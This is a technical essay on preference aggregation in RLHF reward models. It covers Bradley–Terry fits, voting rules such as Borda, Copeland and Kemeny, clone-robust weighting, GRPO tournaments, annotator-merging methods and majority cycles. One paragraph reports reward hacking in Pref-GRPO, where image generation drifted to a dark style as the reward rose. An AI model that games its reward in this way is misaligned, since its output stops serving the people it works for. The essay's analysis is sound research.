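A Bradley–Terry fit can conflict with the majority even when every pair is compared equally often. In another example from the same paper, X beats Y by 3 to 2, X beats Z by 3 to 2, and Y beats Z by 10 to 1. Majorities favour the order X, Y, Z, but the fit puts Y ahead of X by 0.32. With five comparisons for every pair, Y would still come first if it won all five against Z, since it would have seven wins to X's six. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) therefore aren't quite right about Bradley–Terry fits when they say, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, that the 2020 results depend strongly on varying the number of comparisons across pairs. Noothigattu and colleagues also drew win rates at random from all those in which majorities favour a definite order of three answers, and found that the Bradley–Terry fit departed from that order in 16.6% of cases. The exact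 figure is one in six if all pairs are compared equally often.

### A fit that resists near-duplicates

Developers could merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to deal with because there is no obvious point at which two answers stop being the same. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn the problem into a requirement on the fitting method. They represent each answer as a point in space, for instance by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one has two effects:

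- the new answer and its neighbour get rewards that differ by at most δ;
- the reward of every answer already in the pool changes by at most δ.

The definition assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the population, so it concerns the method and not sampling error. It is stricter than the usual requirement on voting rules, which is only that the winner stay the same.

The standard Bradley–Terry fit fails this test. The remedy is to give each answer y a weight w(y) and minimise

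loss = −Σ w(y) w(z) P(y over z) log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

The first sum covers all ordered pairs of answers. In the second, λ is a positive constant that keeps the scores finite. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool, so an isolated answer gets more weight than one with many close neighbours.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with answers placed on a unit square. Answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer at (0.9, 1), close to the third, changes the weights to 0.34, 0.24, 0.025 and 0.395. The third and fourth answers together now have 0.42, slightly more than the third had alone, and the excess shrinks to zero as the fourth moves closer to the third. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate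 clones, provided that each annotator's utility changes only gradually with distance.

The weighted fit ranks answers by their average win rate, counting each opponent in proportion to its weight. For the five annotators, A's score minus B's is still 0.5g − 0.1, but g is now the share of the answer space that belongs to C and its paraphrases, so adding paraphrases of C no longer changes g much. A still ranks above B only if g is above 20%, which depends on how the embedding places the three answers.

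#### The Paris experiment

To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, both to write short descriptions of Paris and to play the annotators who compared them. There were three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

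In one data set, each description focused on food, art or romance, chosen at random. In the other, restaurants were a fourth possible focus, which in effect made food twice as common as romance or art. Each data set had 1,000 comparisons. The researchers trained small neural networks on the embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results of 20 runs.

The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward in the first data set and art the highest in the second. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same average reward in both data sets.

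The earlier arithmetic predicts the standard fit's reversal. If annotators always follow the table, romance's Borda score minus art's is 0.2 − 0.5g, where g is the share of descriptions about food or restaurants. Romance therefore leads when that share is below 40% and art leads when it is above, and the two data sets had shares of 33% and 50%. The experiment confirms that the effect persists when a network with shared parameters produces the scores and each description appears in only one comparison. It doesn't show how often near-duplicates change a result in real training data, because the researchers designed the population and the topics to produce the effect. They point out that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might not fall into such distinct groups.

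#### The price of the weights

Someone has to choose the embedding, the measure of distance, and the boundaries of the space of possible answers. Procaccia and colleagues first used a cube as the space and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points. They acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. They then tried a space limited to points near the observed answers, and romance again came first in both data sets.

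Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the task of detecting duplicates with the task of specifying when two answers count as close. The second task can be just as hard. Two answers to a medical question might differ only in whether they recommend 5 or 50 milligrams of a drug. An embedding could place them close together even though no annotator would consider them equivalent, and the proof's assumption about utilities would then fail. Conversely, a formal and a chatty version of the same advice might land far apart and each get full weight.

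The weighting also treats every part of the answer space as equally important. A developer might prefer to compare each answer with ones the model is likely to produce, or with ones that users find helpful. These are different comparison distributions, and annotators' votes can't determine which is right.

### Win rates within a sampled group

Some recent training methods compare a model's answers with other answers from the same model. They build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, usually divides by the standard deviation, and then makes the answers with positive results more likely. It normally scores each answer separately, but the reward can also be the answer's win rate against the rest of its group.

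*Pref-GRPO* (2025) applies this idea to image generation. Training directly on scores from a reward model called UnifiedReward made the images drift towards a dark style. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the result doesn't improve. *Pref-GRPO* then converted the same scores into win rates by comparing every pair of images in a group, which substantially reduced the drift. Both runs used the same judge, so the improvement came from using relative rewards, not from better judgements.

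*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies group comparisons to agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. As an agent improves, its attempts at a task become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time may put them all between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's random errors are then about as large as the real differences, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies those errors. *ArenaRL* instead has a language model judge the attempts in pairs. It shows the model each pair in both orders and adds the scores to cancel any bias towards the first or second position.

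In a full round robin, every attempt meets every other, and its score is the share of contests it wins. With N attempts, this takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tried four cheaper formats:

- In anchor-based ranking, each attempt meets only one reference attempt, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next word.
- A Swiss-system tournament pairs attempts with identical records for a fixed number of rounds.
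- In double elimination, an attempt drops out after two defeats.
- Seeded single elimination uses the anchor to rank the attempts, then runs a knockout that pairs the strongest with the weakest.

Whatever the format, the final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best attempt to 0 for the worst, so the sizes of the gaps in win rate disappear. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on travel planning with groups of eight. On their Open-Travel benchmark, AI judges compared the trained agents' plans with reference plans:

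| Training | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout came within half a point of the round robin with half as many comparisons. In the main comparison, which used the seeded knockout, ArenaRL reached 41.8%, while GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. On a set of 100 research tasks, ArenaRL won 64.3% of its comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%. But these last two figures cover only the tasks on which an agent produced a valid answer, which GRPO did on 17% of tasks and ArenaRL on 99%.

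The gaps are large, but pairwise comparison may not explain all of them. ArenaRL's judge received the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer, while the judge for the GRPO runs received only the final answer. A fairer test would give both judges the same material.

The near-tie between the knockout and the round robin also reflects the verdicts of AI judges that follow set criteria. When people disagree, the two formats can favour different answers. If the five annotators decided each knockout match by majority vote, B would win from any starting position. In a round robin scored by average win rate, A would win if enough of the opponents were C.

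Anchor-based ranking is an extreme case because it compares every answer with the same one. By the annotators' win rates, B ranks first when A is the anchor, and A ranks first when C is the anchor. When B is the anchor, A and C both win 40% of the time and get the same reward, although all five annotators prefer A to C.

### When the policy supplies the opponents

A full round robin scored by win rates is a Borda count with the policy as its comparison distribution. Suppose the policy draws N answers independently and a randomly chosen annotator decides each contest. One of those answers, y, faces N − 1 opponents, and against each of them its chance of winning is the average of P(y over z) over answers z drawn from the policy. The average over all N − 1 contests is the same number, which is y's Borda score. (If the judge always returned the majority's verdict, the round robin would count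 majority victories, which is a different voting rule.)

A single group can differ a lot from the policy as a whole. In a group of eight answers with at least one A and one B, A has the higher expected win rate if two or more are C, and otherwise B does.

Each contest has exactly one winner, so the win rates in a group always average 50%. A policy cannot raise its average reward, even if its answers improve. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO still responds to such rewards and amplifies them by a factor of K/(K − 1) for groups of K answers. Training is better understood as a contest in which some answers gain probability as others lose it, and each change in the policy changes the opponents that later answers face.

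To see where this leads, start with a policy that gives A, B and C equally often. In each round, multiply each answer's probability by the exponential of five times its current win rate, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 2% |
| 3 | 41% | 59% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% | almost 0% |

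A gains most in the first round because a third of its opponents are C, which it always beats. But C loses to both rivals, and once its share of the policy falls below 20%, which happens soon, B's win rate is higher than A's. With the same opinions and starting policy, the Bradley–Terry fit with β at 10 produced a model that gives A 95.5% of the time. That fit compared the answers once, in the original mixture, whereas here each round compares them in the latest mixture.

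This outcome generalizes beyond the example. A Condorcet winner's average win rate stays above 50% as long as the policy produces any other answer, so its probability keeps growing if the updates are small. The argument requires the starting policy to produce the Condorcet winner at least occasionally, and it does not apply when no answer beats all the others.

A penalty for moving away from the old model can stop the process early. The policy then settles where

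p(y) = q(y) × exp(β × Borda(y)) / Z

This looks like the earlier formula for the best policy, but the Borda scores now depend on p. If the old model gave the three answers equally often, A and B tie at 40% each when β is about 2.3, and C gets 20%. A leads at smaller β, where C is more common, and B leads at larger β. At β = 10, the shares are about 31% for A, 64% for B and 5% for C. When the reward is fixed, β only controls how strongly the policy favours the answer with the highest reward, but when the reward is the win rate against the policy, β can also change which answer has the highest reward.

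Near-duplicates matter less in this setting, because if the policy divides C's probability among several paraphrases, C's total share and all the win rates stay the same. The answers the policy starts out giving matter more. If they are often poor ones like C, training will initially favour answers that beat them by a wide margin, and this may persist throughout a short or heavily penalised run.

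Comparing answers in groups also takes more computation than scoring them separately, and it relies on the judge's consistency. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of rewards for image generation, reports that Qwen3.5-9B had an inconsistency rate of 54.7% when judging pairs, even though its accuracy was similar in both presentation orders. The study therefore uses pairwise preferences to train a reward model but has the model score each image separately during reinforcement learning, so computation grows only in proportion to group size. *IRPM* (2026) also trains a reward model on preference pairs to score answers one at a time, to avoid the computation that pairwise judging requires. In both approaches, the reward again stays fixed while the policy changes, and the comparison distribution is again whatever mixture of answers went into the preference data.

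## The majority graph and majority-vote labels

B beats both A and C by majority, however often each answer appears in the comparisons. A reward based on majorities can therefore avoid the Borda count's dependence on the pool when ranking A and B. Developers can get such a reward by changing only the labels. They collect several annotators' votes on each pair, keep the majority's verdict, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to that single label as if everyone had agreed. Halpern and colleagues point out that this fit follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by Copeland score, the number of other answers each one beats by majority.

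### From win rates to wins

For the five annotators, the majority labels are B over A, B over C and A over C. B has a Copeland score of 2, A has 1 and C has 0, so B comes first.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the fitted rewards follow the Copeland order when every pair of answers has one majority label. Their proof is the Borda proof with each win rate replaced by 1 or 0, so an answer's wins are now its majority victories, and an answer with more of them gets a higher reward.

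A Condorcet winner among n answers has a score of n − 1, which no other answer can reach, so it always comes first. If the majority graph has no loops, the scores run from n − 1 down to 0 and the fit reproduces the majority's order. Copeland also satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then y beats z and every answer that z beats, so y's score is at least one higher.

### Rewards without a limit

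As with Borda, the proof needs the loss to have a minimum at finite rewards, and with majority labels it often has none. B wins both of its labels, so raising its reward always lowers the loss. The same is true of any Condorcet winner, so the equations in the proof have no solution in exactly the cases where the result is supposed to guarantee that this winner ranks first.

The remedy is the same small penalty on squared scores as in the Borda fit. Minimise

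loss = −Σ log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ) + (λ/2) Σ r(y)²

where the first sum covers the labelled pairs, the second covers the answers, and λ is a positive constant. Setting the slope for answer y to zero gives

Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) + λ r(y) = Copeland score of y, summing over every other answer z

Add ½ to both sides, as in the Borda proof, and the left side becomes G(r(y)), where

G(t) = Σ σ( t − r(z) ) + λt, summing over all answers z, including y

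G is the same strictly increasing function for every answer, so a higher Copeland score still means a higher reward for every positive λ. The size of the gaps can change, as the example shows. The last column gives B's share of answers after training with β = 1, assuming the old model gave all three answers equally often.

| λ | Reward of B | Reward of A | Reward of C | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
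| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0 | −1.76 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 0 | −3.39 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0 | −5.25 | 99.5% |

The annotators' opinions are the same in every row. With win rates, a gap in reward gives some information about how people split, but here its size depends on a constant that the developer chose. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting* that when training has no explicit penalty, weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, or early stopping can play the same role.

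The proof above assumes that every pair appears equally often. Unequal frequencies can change the order when λ is large, but not when λ is small enough and the graph has no loops. Without loops, some set of rewards satisfies all the labels at once, and the loss can approach zero only if every winner's reward is far above its loser's. With a small enough λ, B therefore stays first whether C makes up 5% of the pool or 50%.

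### Two populations, one majority graph

That stability comes from ignoring the margins. The comparison below is between the five annotators and a second population, in which B wins 99% of the votes against each rival and A beats C by 51% to 49%. The rewards are shifted so that C has 0.

| | Running example | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 99% |
| B over C | 60% | 99% |
| A over C | 100% | 51% |
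| Rewards fitted to all votes | A 1.55, B 1.24 | B 4.62, A 0.04 |
| Rewards fitted to majority labels, λ = 0.1 | B 3.52, A 1.76 | B 3.52, A 1.76 |

Both populations have the same arrows, so majority labels give them the same rewards. The fit to all votes gives A and C nearly equal rewards in the second population. If the old model produced A and C equally often and β is 10, the new model produces A about 1.5 times as often as C. With majority labels, it produces A about 40 million times as often. If two people in a hundred switched from preferring A to preferring C, that ratio would reverse, and the model would produce C about 40 million times as often as A.

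Developers usually justify majority labels as a way to remove noise, and Halpern and colleagues describe them the same way. But if split votes are noise around a shared truth, the size of the split is evidence of how far apart the two answers are, and a majority label discards that evidence. Majority labels make more sense for a developer who believes that people disagree and that the larger group should decide, however small its majority.

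### Kemeny and ranked pairs

Two other voting rules look at the size of each majority as well as its direction. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. The simplest algorithm is:

1. List every possible ranking of the answers.
2. For each ranking, go through the pairs and count the votes that prefer the lower answer to the higher one.
3. Choose the ranking with the smallest total.

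The five annotators cast 15 votes over the three pairs. The ranking B, A, C contradicts four of them: the two for A over B and the two for C over B. A, B, C contradicts five votes, A, C, B contradicts six, and the other three rankings contradict nine or more. The Kemeny ranking is therefore B, A, C. Three answers have only six possible rankings, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so checking every ranking soon becomes impractical.

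Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman devised, builds a ranking one majority at a time:

1. Sort the majority victories from the largest to the smallest.
2. Lock in the largest.
3. Go down the list and lock in each further victory, unless it would contradict a chain of victories already locked in.
4. Read off the ranking.

In the example, the rule locks in A over C by 5 to 0, then B over A and B over C by 3 to 2 each. These results don't conflict, so the ranking is again B, A, C.

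Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs always agree when the majority graph has no loops. A ranking that follows every arrow contradicts only the minority on each pair, which is the fewest votes possible, and ranked pairs never has to skip a victory. The margins affect the result only when majorities run in a loop. For example, suppose that 100 people compare four answers as follows:

| Majority victory | Votes |
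|---|---|
| X over Z | 62–38 |
| Y over Z | 61–39 |
| X over Y | 60–40 |
| Z over W | 57–43 |
| W over X | 55–45 |
| W over Y | 54–46 |

W and X have two victories each, so they tie for first place under Copeland. Ranked pairs locks in the first four victories, which place X and Y above Z and Z above W. It then has to skip W's victories over X and Y, so its ranking is X, Y, Z, W, which contradicts 269 votes. Kemeny moves W from last to first. Its ranking of W, X, Y, Z contradicts 265 votes, because overruling Z's 57–43 victory over W adds fewer contradicted votes than overruling W's two smaller victories.

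Both rules use margins to decide the order, but the ranking they produce doesn't include the margins. If developers split that ranking into pairs to train a reward model, narrow and wide wins again get the same label.

### Losses designed to follow a voting rule

Developers can also leave the votes alone and change the loss. An and colleagues propose two losses of this kind. Write t for the chosen answer's lead in reward over the rejected one. The Soft Kemeny loss for a single vote is

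loss = σ( −t / τ )

where τ is a positive constant that controls how sharp the step is. As τ shrinks, the loss approaches 0 if the rewards agree with the vote and 1 if they contradict it. The total then counts the contradicted votes, as Kemeny's rule does. The ordinary loss keeps growing the further a chosen answer trails, but the Soft Kemeny loss never exceeds 1.

The cap makes the slope of the loss nearly zero wherever the gap is large compared with τ, even if the wrong answer is ahead. Training would therefore correct such an error very slowly. An and colleagues prove that the slope always points in the right direction, but they make no claims about whether training reaches the optimum.

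Their Soft Copeland loss is −s(t) plus a small penalty on t², where s is a smooth step from about −1 to about 1. I doubt that it implements Copeland's rule. If a share P of people prefer y to z and y leads by t, the average loss on the pair, apart from the penalty, is

−(2P − 1) s(t)

The factor 2P − 1 is y's margin over z, so a unanimous victory counts five times as much as a 60–40 one. As the step sharpens and the penalty shrinks, minimising the total becomes Kemeny's objective of agreeing with as many votes as possible. In the four-answer example, this limit would put W alone in first place, while Copeland ties W and X. An and colleagues prove that their loss follows the majority on any single pair. They also prove that a smooth score computed from the fitted rewards approaches a count of wins, but these are wins according to the rewards, not the voters.

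The loss may still be useful, because the distinction disappears when the majority graph has no loops, and Kemeny always ranks a Condorcet winner first. In tests with five, seven or nine invented alternatives, An and colleagues found that Soft Copeland chose the Copeland winner when majorities were stable, and that Soft Kemeny was consistently closer to Kemeny's ranking than the Bradley–Terry fit was. The tests gave each alternative its own free score and did not use a language model.

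A third option is to keep the Bradley–Terry loss and give some pairs more weight. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that suitable weights can make the fit respect both unanimity and majorities. The running example suggests why, since B overtakes A once the pair A and B has more than twice the weight of each other pair.

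### Does one label per pair already respect majorities?

Many developers pay for only one label per pair, and Xiao and colleagues argue that this explains why RLHF works well in practice despite its theoretical faults. Their assumption is that, for any two answers to a prompt, exactly one annotator records a preference. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form a loop. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, as it would be after a majority vote. Their theorem states that under this assumption the Bradley–Terry fit ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduces the majority's order if the majorities form one. (The fit again needs a penalty to keep the rewards finite.)

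But the "majority" in this theorem is a majority of one. If 60% of people prefer B to A, a single label records the minority's view 40% of the time. Suppose that a different person, drawn at random from a large population that divides like the five annotators, labels each of the three pairs:

| Labels | Chance | Order of the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| B over A, B over C, A over C | 36% | B, A, C |
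| A over B, B over C, A over C | 24% | A, B, C |
| A over B, C over B, A over C | 16% | A, C, B |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 24% | all equal |

The theorem holds in every row, since the fit always follows the recorded labels. B, the population's Condorcet winner, gets the highest reward without a tie only 36% of the time, compared with 40% for A. In the last row, A and C get the same reward although everyone prefers A to C. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can violate unanimity under their assumption. If one person labels all three pairs, the fit copies that person's ranking, and B comes first 60% of the time.

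This calculation gives each prompt its own free scores. A reward model shares its parameters across prompts, and its training data may include thousands of prompts that divide people in much the same way. Suppose the model learns to recognise answers like A, B and C but can't tell these prompts apart. Across the whole data set, 60% of the labels for the pair A and B then favour B and 40% favour A. The average loss on the pair equals the loss for the full set of votes, so the model learns the Borda order, which ranks A first.

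*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows a similar equivalence in image classification, where drawing one annotator's label per image at the start of each pass through the data has the same expected objective as training on the full distribution of labels. Preference data sets normally fix each label once, so a model that sees the data many times could memorise individual labels instead of averaging over them. Real reward models presumably fall between memorising and averaging, but B fails to win on most prompts at either extreme.

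Taking a majority vote among a few annotators helps less than one might expect. In this population, the recorded label favours B over A and B over C with the same probability, q. Averaged over many similar prompts, B's win total is 2q and A's is 2 − q, so B leads only if q is above two-thirds.

| Label recorded for each pair | q | Highest reward | Lead over the other front-runner |
|---|---|---|---|
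| One person's choice | 60% | A | 0.31 |
| Majority of three people | 64.8% | A | 0.09 |
| Majority of five people | 68.3% | B | 0.08 |

With three annotators per pair, developers who believe they have adopted majority rule would still train the model towards A. Even with five, the label contradicts the population's majority 32% of the time, and reducing that to below 5% would take about 65 annotators.

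Xiao and colleagues call this arrangement's respect for majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of annotation. They recommend explicit majority labels wherever several people judge the same pair.

### How real data sets merge annotators

Some public data sets with several annotators per pair use methods other than a simple majority vote. OpenAssistant is a collection of 161,443 messages that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated. Volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message, and Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report merging conflicting rankings with "a variant of Tideman's method", a form of ranked pairs. Standard ranked pairs gives the same pairwise labels as majority voting unless the majorities contain a loop, in which case it overrules some of the smaller majorities.

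NVIDIA's HelpSteer releases use a different method. For the 40,476 comparisons described by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five annotators each chose a score from −3, meaning that the first answer is much better, to 3, meaning that the second is. The scale has no zero. The researchers then processed the scores in four steps:

1. Keep the three scores that agree most with one another.
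2. Discard the comparison if those three differ by more than two points.
3. Average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave comparisons with a result of 0 out of reward-model training.

With these steps, the reward model trains only on comparisons where the three annotators left after step 1 all favour the same answer. If they disagree about which answer is better, step 2 removes the comparison unless all their scores are −1 or 1. In that case, the scores average 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0, and step 4 removes the comparison. Step 1 can remove two dissenters out of five annotators as outliers, so a 3–2 split may enter training as if it were unanimous.

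The filter removes a lot of data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 22% of comparisons in the previous release, which used the same merging method, ended at 0. The aim was to avoid training on cases where the "ground-truth preference" is uncertain. Wang and colleagues similarly take large disagreements as a sign that a task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. Their data have a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement), but they calculated it after removing the outliers and the most disputed comparisons, and they list that filtering as one reason the figure is high.

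Removing disputed pairs can also change the winner. In the same population as before, with three annotators per pair and many similar prompts, all three agree on A and B only 28% of the time, and they favour B in 77% of those cases. The figures are the same for B over C, while every comparison of A and C is kept. A Bradley–Terry fit to the remaining data puts B ahead of A by 0.33, whereas a fit to majority labels from the same annotators would put A first. The filter raises the majority's share in the disputed pairs, but it also hides how many people disagreed.

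Data sets that keep the individual votes leave this decision open. MultiPref has four annotations for each pair of answers, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). An even number of votes can tie, which leaves no majority label. Four people drawn from a population divided 60–40 will split 2–2 about 35% of the time, and developers then have to break the tie or drop the pair.

### Experiments with majority, individual and soft labels

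Researchers who train text and image classifiers have more directly compared ways of handling disagreement among annotators. A hard label names one category, usually the majority's choice, while a soft label gives the share of annotators who chose each category. A model can also learn from individual annotators' labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech, does this by giving a shared language model a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators.

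The clearest gain for soft labels comes from *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026). An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label these "none". A model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit enthymemes in the test set, while one trained on soft labels found 70.6%. The two models shared an architecture and data but differed in training objective as well as labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping the disagreement, as the paper acknowledges.

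Results were less favourable in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which deals with sexism in several Arabic dialects. Training on soft or individual labels changed which comments the models and annotators agreed on more than it changed how closely they agreed overall. The soft-label models were also poor at identifying disputed comments. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they beat a simple word-frequency baseline by only 0.01 to 0.08.

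The number of votes also matters. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because, when annotators systematically disagree, the distribution of their votes is a far better estimate of the population than any single vote. But a distribution based on three votes is still a crude estimate. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that when each image had only a few annotations, training on individual votes worked better than training on the soft label computed from them. With the full set of annotations, the two did equally well.

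None of these experiments trains a reward model on pairs of chatbot answers, so the results may not apply to reward models. A classifier can match each example's distribution of votes separately, but a Bradley–Terry reward has only one score per answer, so it can't match the five annotators' three win rates even with perfect soft labels. For such a reward, soft labels and individual votes give the same total loss if each vote counts equally, because the loss is a sum over votes, whereas majority labels change the total. A useful experiment would train reward models on all the votes and on majority labels from the same annotators, then test them on pairs where a large new sample of people disagrees. Accuracy against held-out majority labels would not show which training labels are better, because using that measure means assuming that the majority is right.

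## Majority cycles, and targets that are distributions

In the running example, majorities put the answers in a definite order: B, then A, then C. But majorities don't always produce an order. Take three new annotators with these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Each of the three annotators is consistent, yet annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority graph therefore contains a loop, called a majority cycle. This is possible because each majority consists of a different pair of people.

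### Why no score can represent a cycle

A reward that followed these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), so A would have to score higher than itself. The Bradley–Terry model shows how large the mismatch is. Differences in score around a loop always cancel:

( r(A) − r(B) ) + ( r(B) − r(C) ) + ( r(C) − r(A) ) = 0

A reward difference must equal the log of the odds, log 2, to predict a win rate of 2/3. Three such differences would add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but differences around a cycle must sum to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Majority labels lead to the same tie, because each answer wins one contest.

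Equal rewards would leave the old model unchanged, but sampling error breaks the tie. With about 2,000 comparisons spread over the three pairs, chance typically separates two of the rewards by about 0.06. With β at 50, that gap multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 19. Maura-Rivero and colleagues observed this kind of collapse when they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 2,048 synthetic choices among three colours, drawn from a population with exactly this cycle. After standard RLHF, the model named the same arbitrary colour every time.

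Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair ties, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. Replacing Bradley–Terry with another scoring formula therefore would not help when there is a cycle. They also show that it is enough to check triples, because any cycle implies a cycle of three answers. Suppose x, y and z are the first three answers in the shortest cycle, so that x beats y and y beats z. If z beats x, these three form a cycle. If x beats z, leaving out y gives a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction.

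### Splitting the data into scores and a remainder

Scores can still capture part of a cyclic data set, and one can measure how much. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a method for this that became known as HodgeRank:

1. For each pair that people compared, compute a number for the strength of the collective preference, such as the log odds or the margin.
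2. Find the scores whose differences come closest to these numbers in total squared error, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons.
3. Subtract the score differences from the data. The remainder consists entirely of loops.

For an example that isn't symmetrical, let three people hold each of the rankings above and add a tenth person who ranks the answers C, B, A. Now A beats B by 60%, B beats C by 60%, and C beats A by 70%. The log odds around the loop add up to 1.66. With equal weights, the method assigns a third of this sum to each pair as the cyclic part, and what is left fits a set of scores (the figures are rounded):

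| | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| C over A | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The scores rank the answers C, B, A. The part explained by the scores and the cyclic part are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total, and the cyclic part makes up 88% of it. Jiang and colleagues use the size of this remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and by that measure this ranking would be unreliable.

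They divide the remainder into inconsistencies within triangles and inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops, which can happen when some pairs were never compared. If nearly all of the remainder lies within triangles, a ranking may still be reliable at a coarse level. In their example, food lovers might disagree in a cyclic way about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first.

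A cyclic remainder doesn't require a majority cycle. The original five annotators have no cycle, but their data are far from additive. A's win over C is unanimous, so its log odds are infinite, and this example uses margins instead. Around the loop from A to C to B and back to A, the margins are 100, −20 and 20 points, which add up to 100. The cyclic part is a third of that, 33 points per pair. The score part puts A ahead of B by 13 points and the cyclic part favours B by 33, so B wins by the observed 20. With margins and equal weights, the score part always ranks answers in Borda order, so any conflict between Borda and the majority on a pair comes from the cyclic part. A majority cycle appears only when the cyclic part outweighs the score part all the way round a loop.

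Some recent preference models are designed to learn both parts. The General Preference Model represents each answer by a vector. In two dimensions, its log odds for a pair depend on the sine of the angle from one vector to the other, so three vectors 120 degrees apart form a cycle. No vector in those two dimensions can represent a fourth answer that beats all three, because the three surround the circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding dimensions solves this for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which no vector can represent an answer that beats every member. The paper's model gives each answer a scalar reward as well as a vector, so a generally better answer can have a higher reward.

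### How common are cycles?

Three answers can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of all ways of dividing a population among these six rankings produce a cycle. For larger numbers of answers, they assume that people's rankings are random. In the simplest case, called impartial culture, each annotator independently draws a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. With three or more annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle among n answers is then at least 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

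A short calculation shows why the chance of having no majority cycle falls at least exponentially with the number of answers. Three annotators can rank three answers in 216 ways, 12 of which produce a cycle, so random rankings produce one with probability 1/18. If a longer list is split into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, and the chance that none contains a cycle is 17/18 to the power of the number of groups. That is 56% for 30 answers and 0.3% for 300. The chance of having no cycle anywhere in the list is even lower, because triples that span groups can be cyclic too.

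Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which answers have different weights and each annotator ranks them from the top down, choosing the next answer with probability proportional to its weight. Under this model, the chance that a random person prefers y to z is y's weight divided by the sum of both weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A scalar reward therefore describes the whole population perfectly, and if the weights differ, the population has no majority cycle. The Luce assumption thus does not support their broad conclusion that RLHF cannot fully capture human preferences. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel votes on many answers of similar quality, and for any fixed list of answers with different weights they would vanish as the panel grew. The theorem is a good reason to distrust majority votes from a few annotators, but it is not evidence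 that large populations have cyclic preferences.

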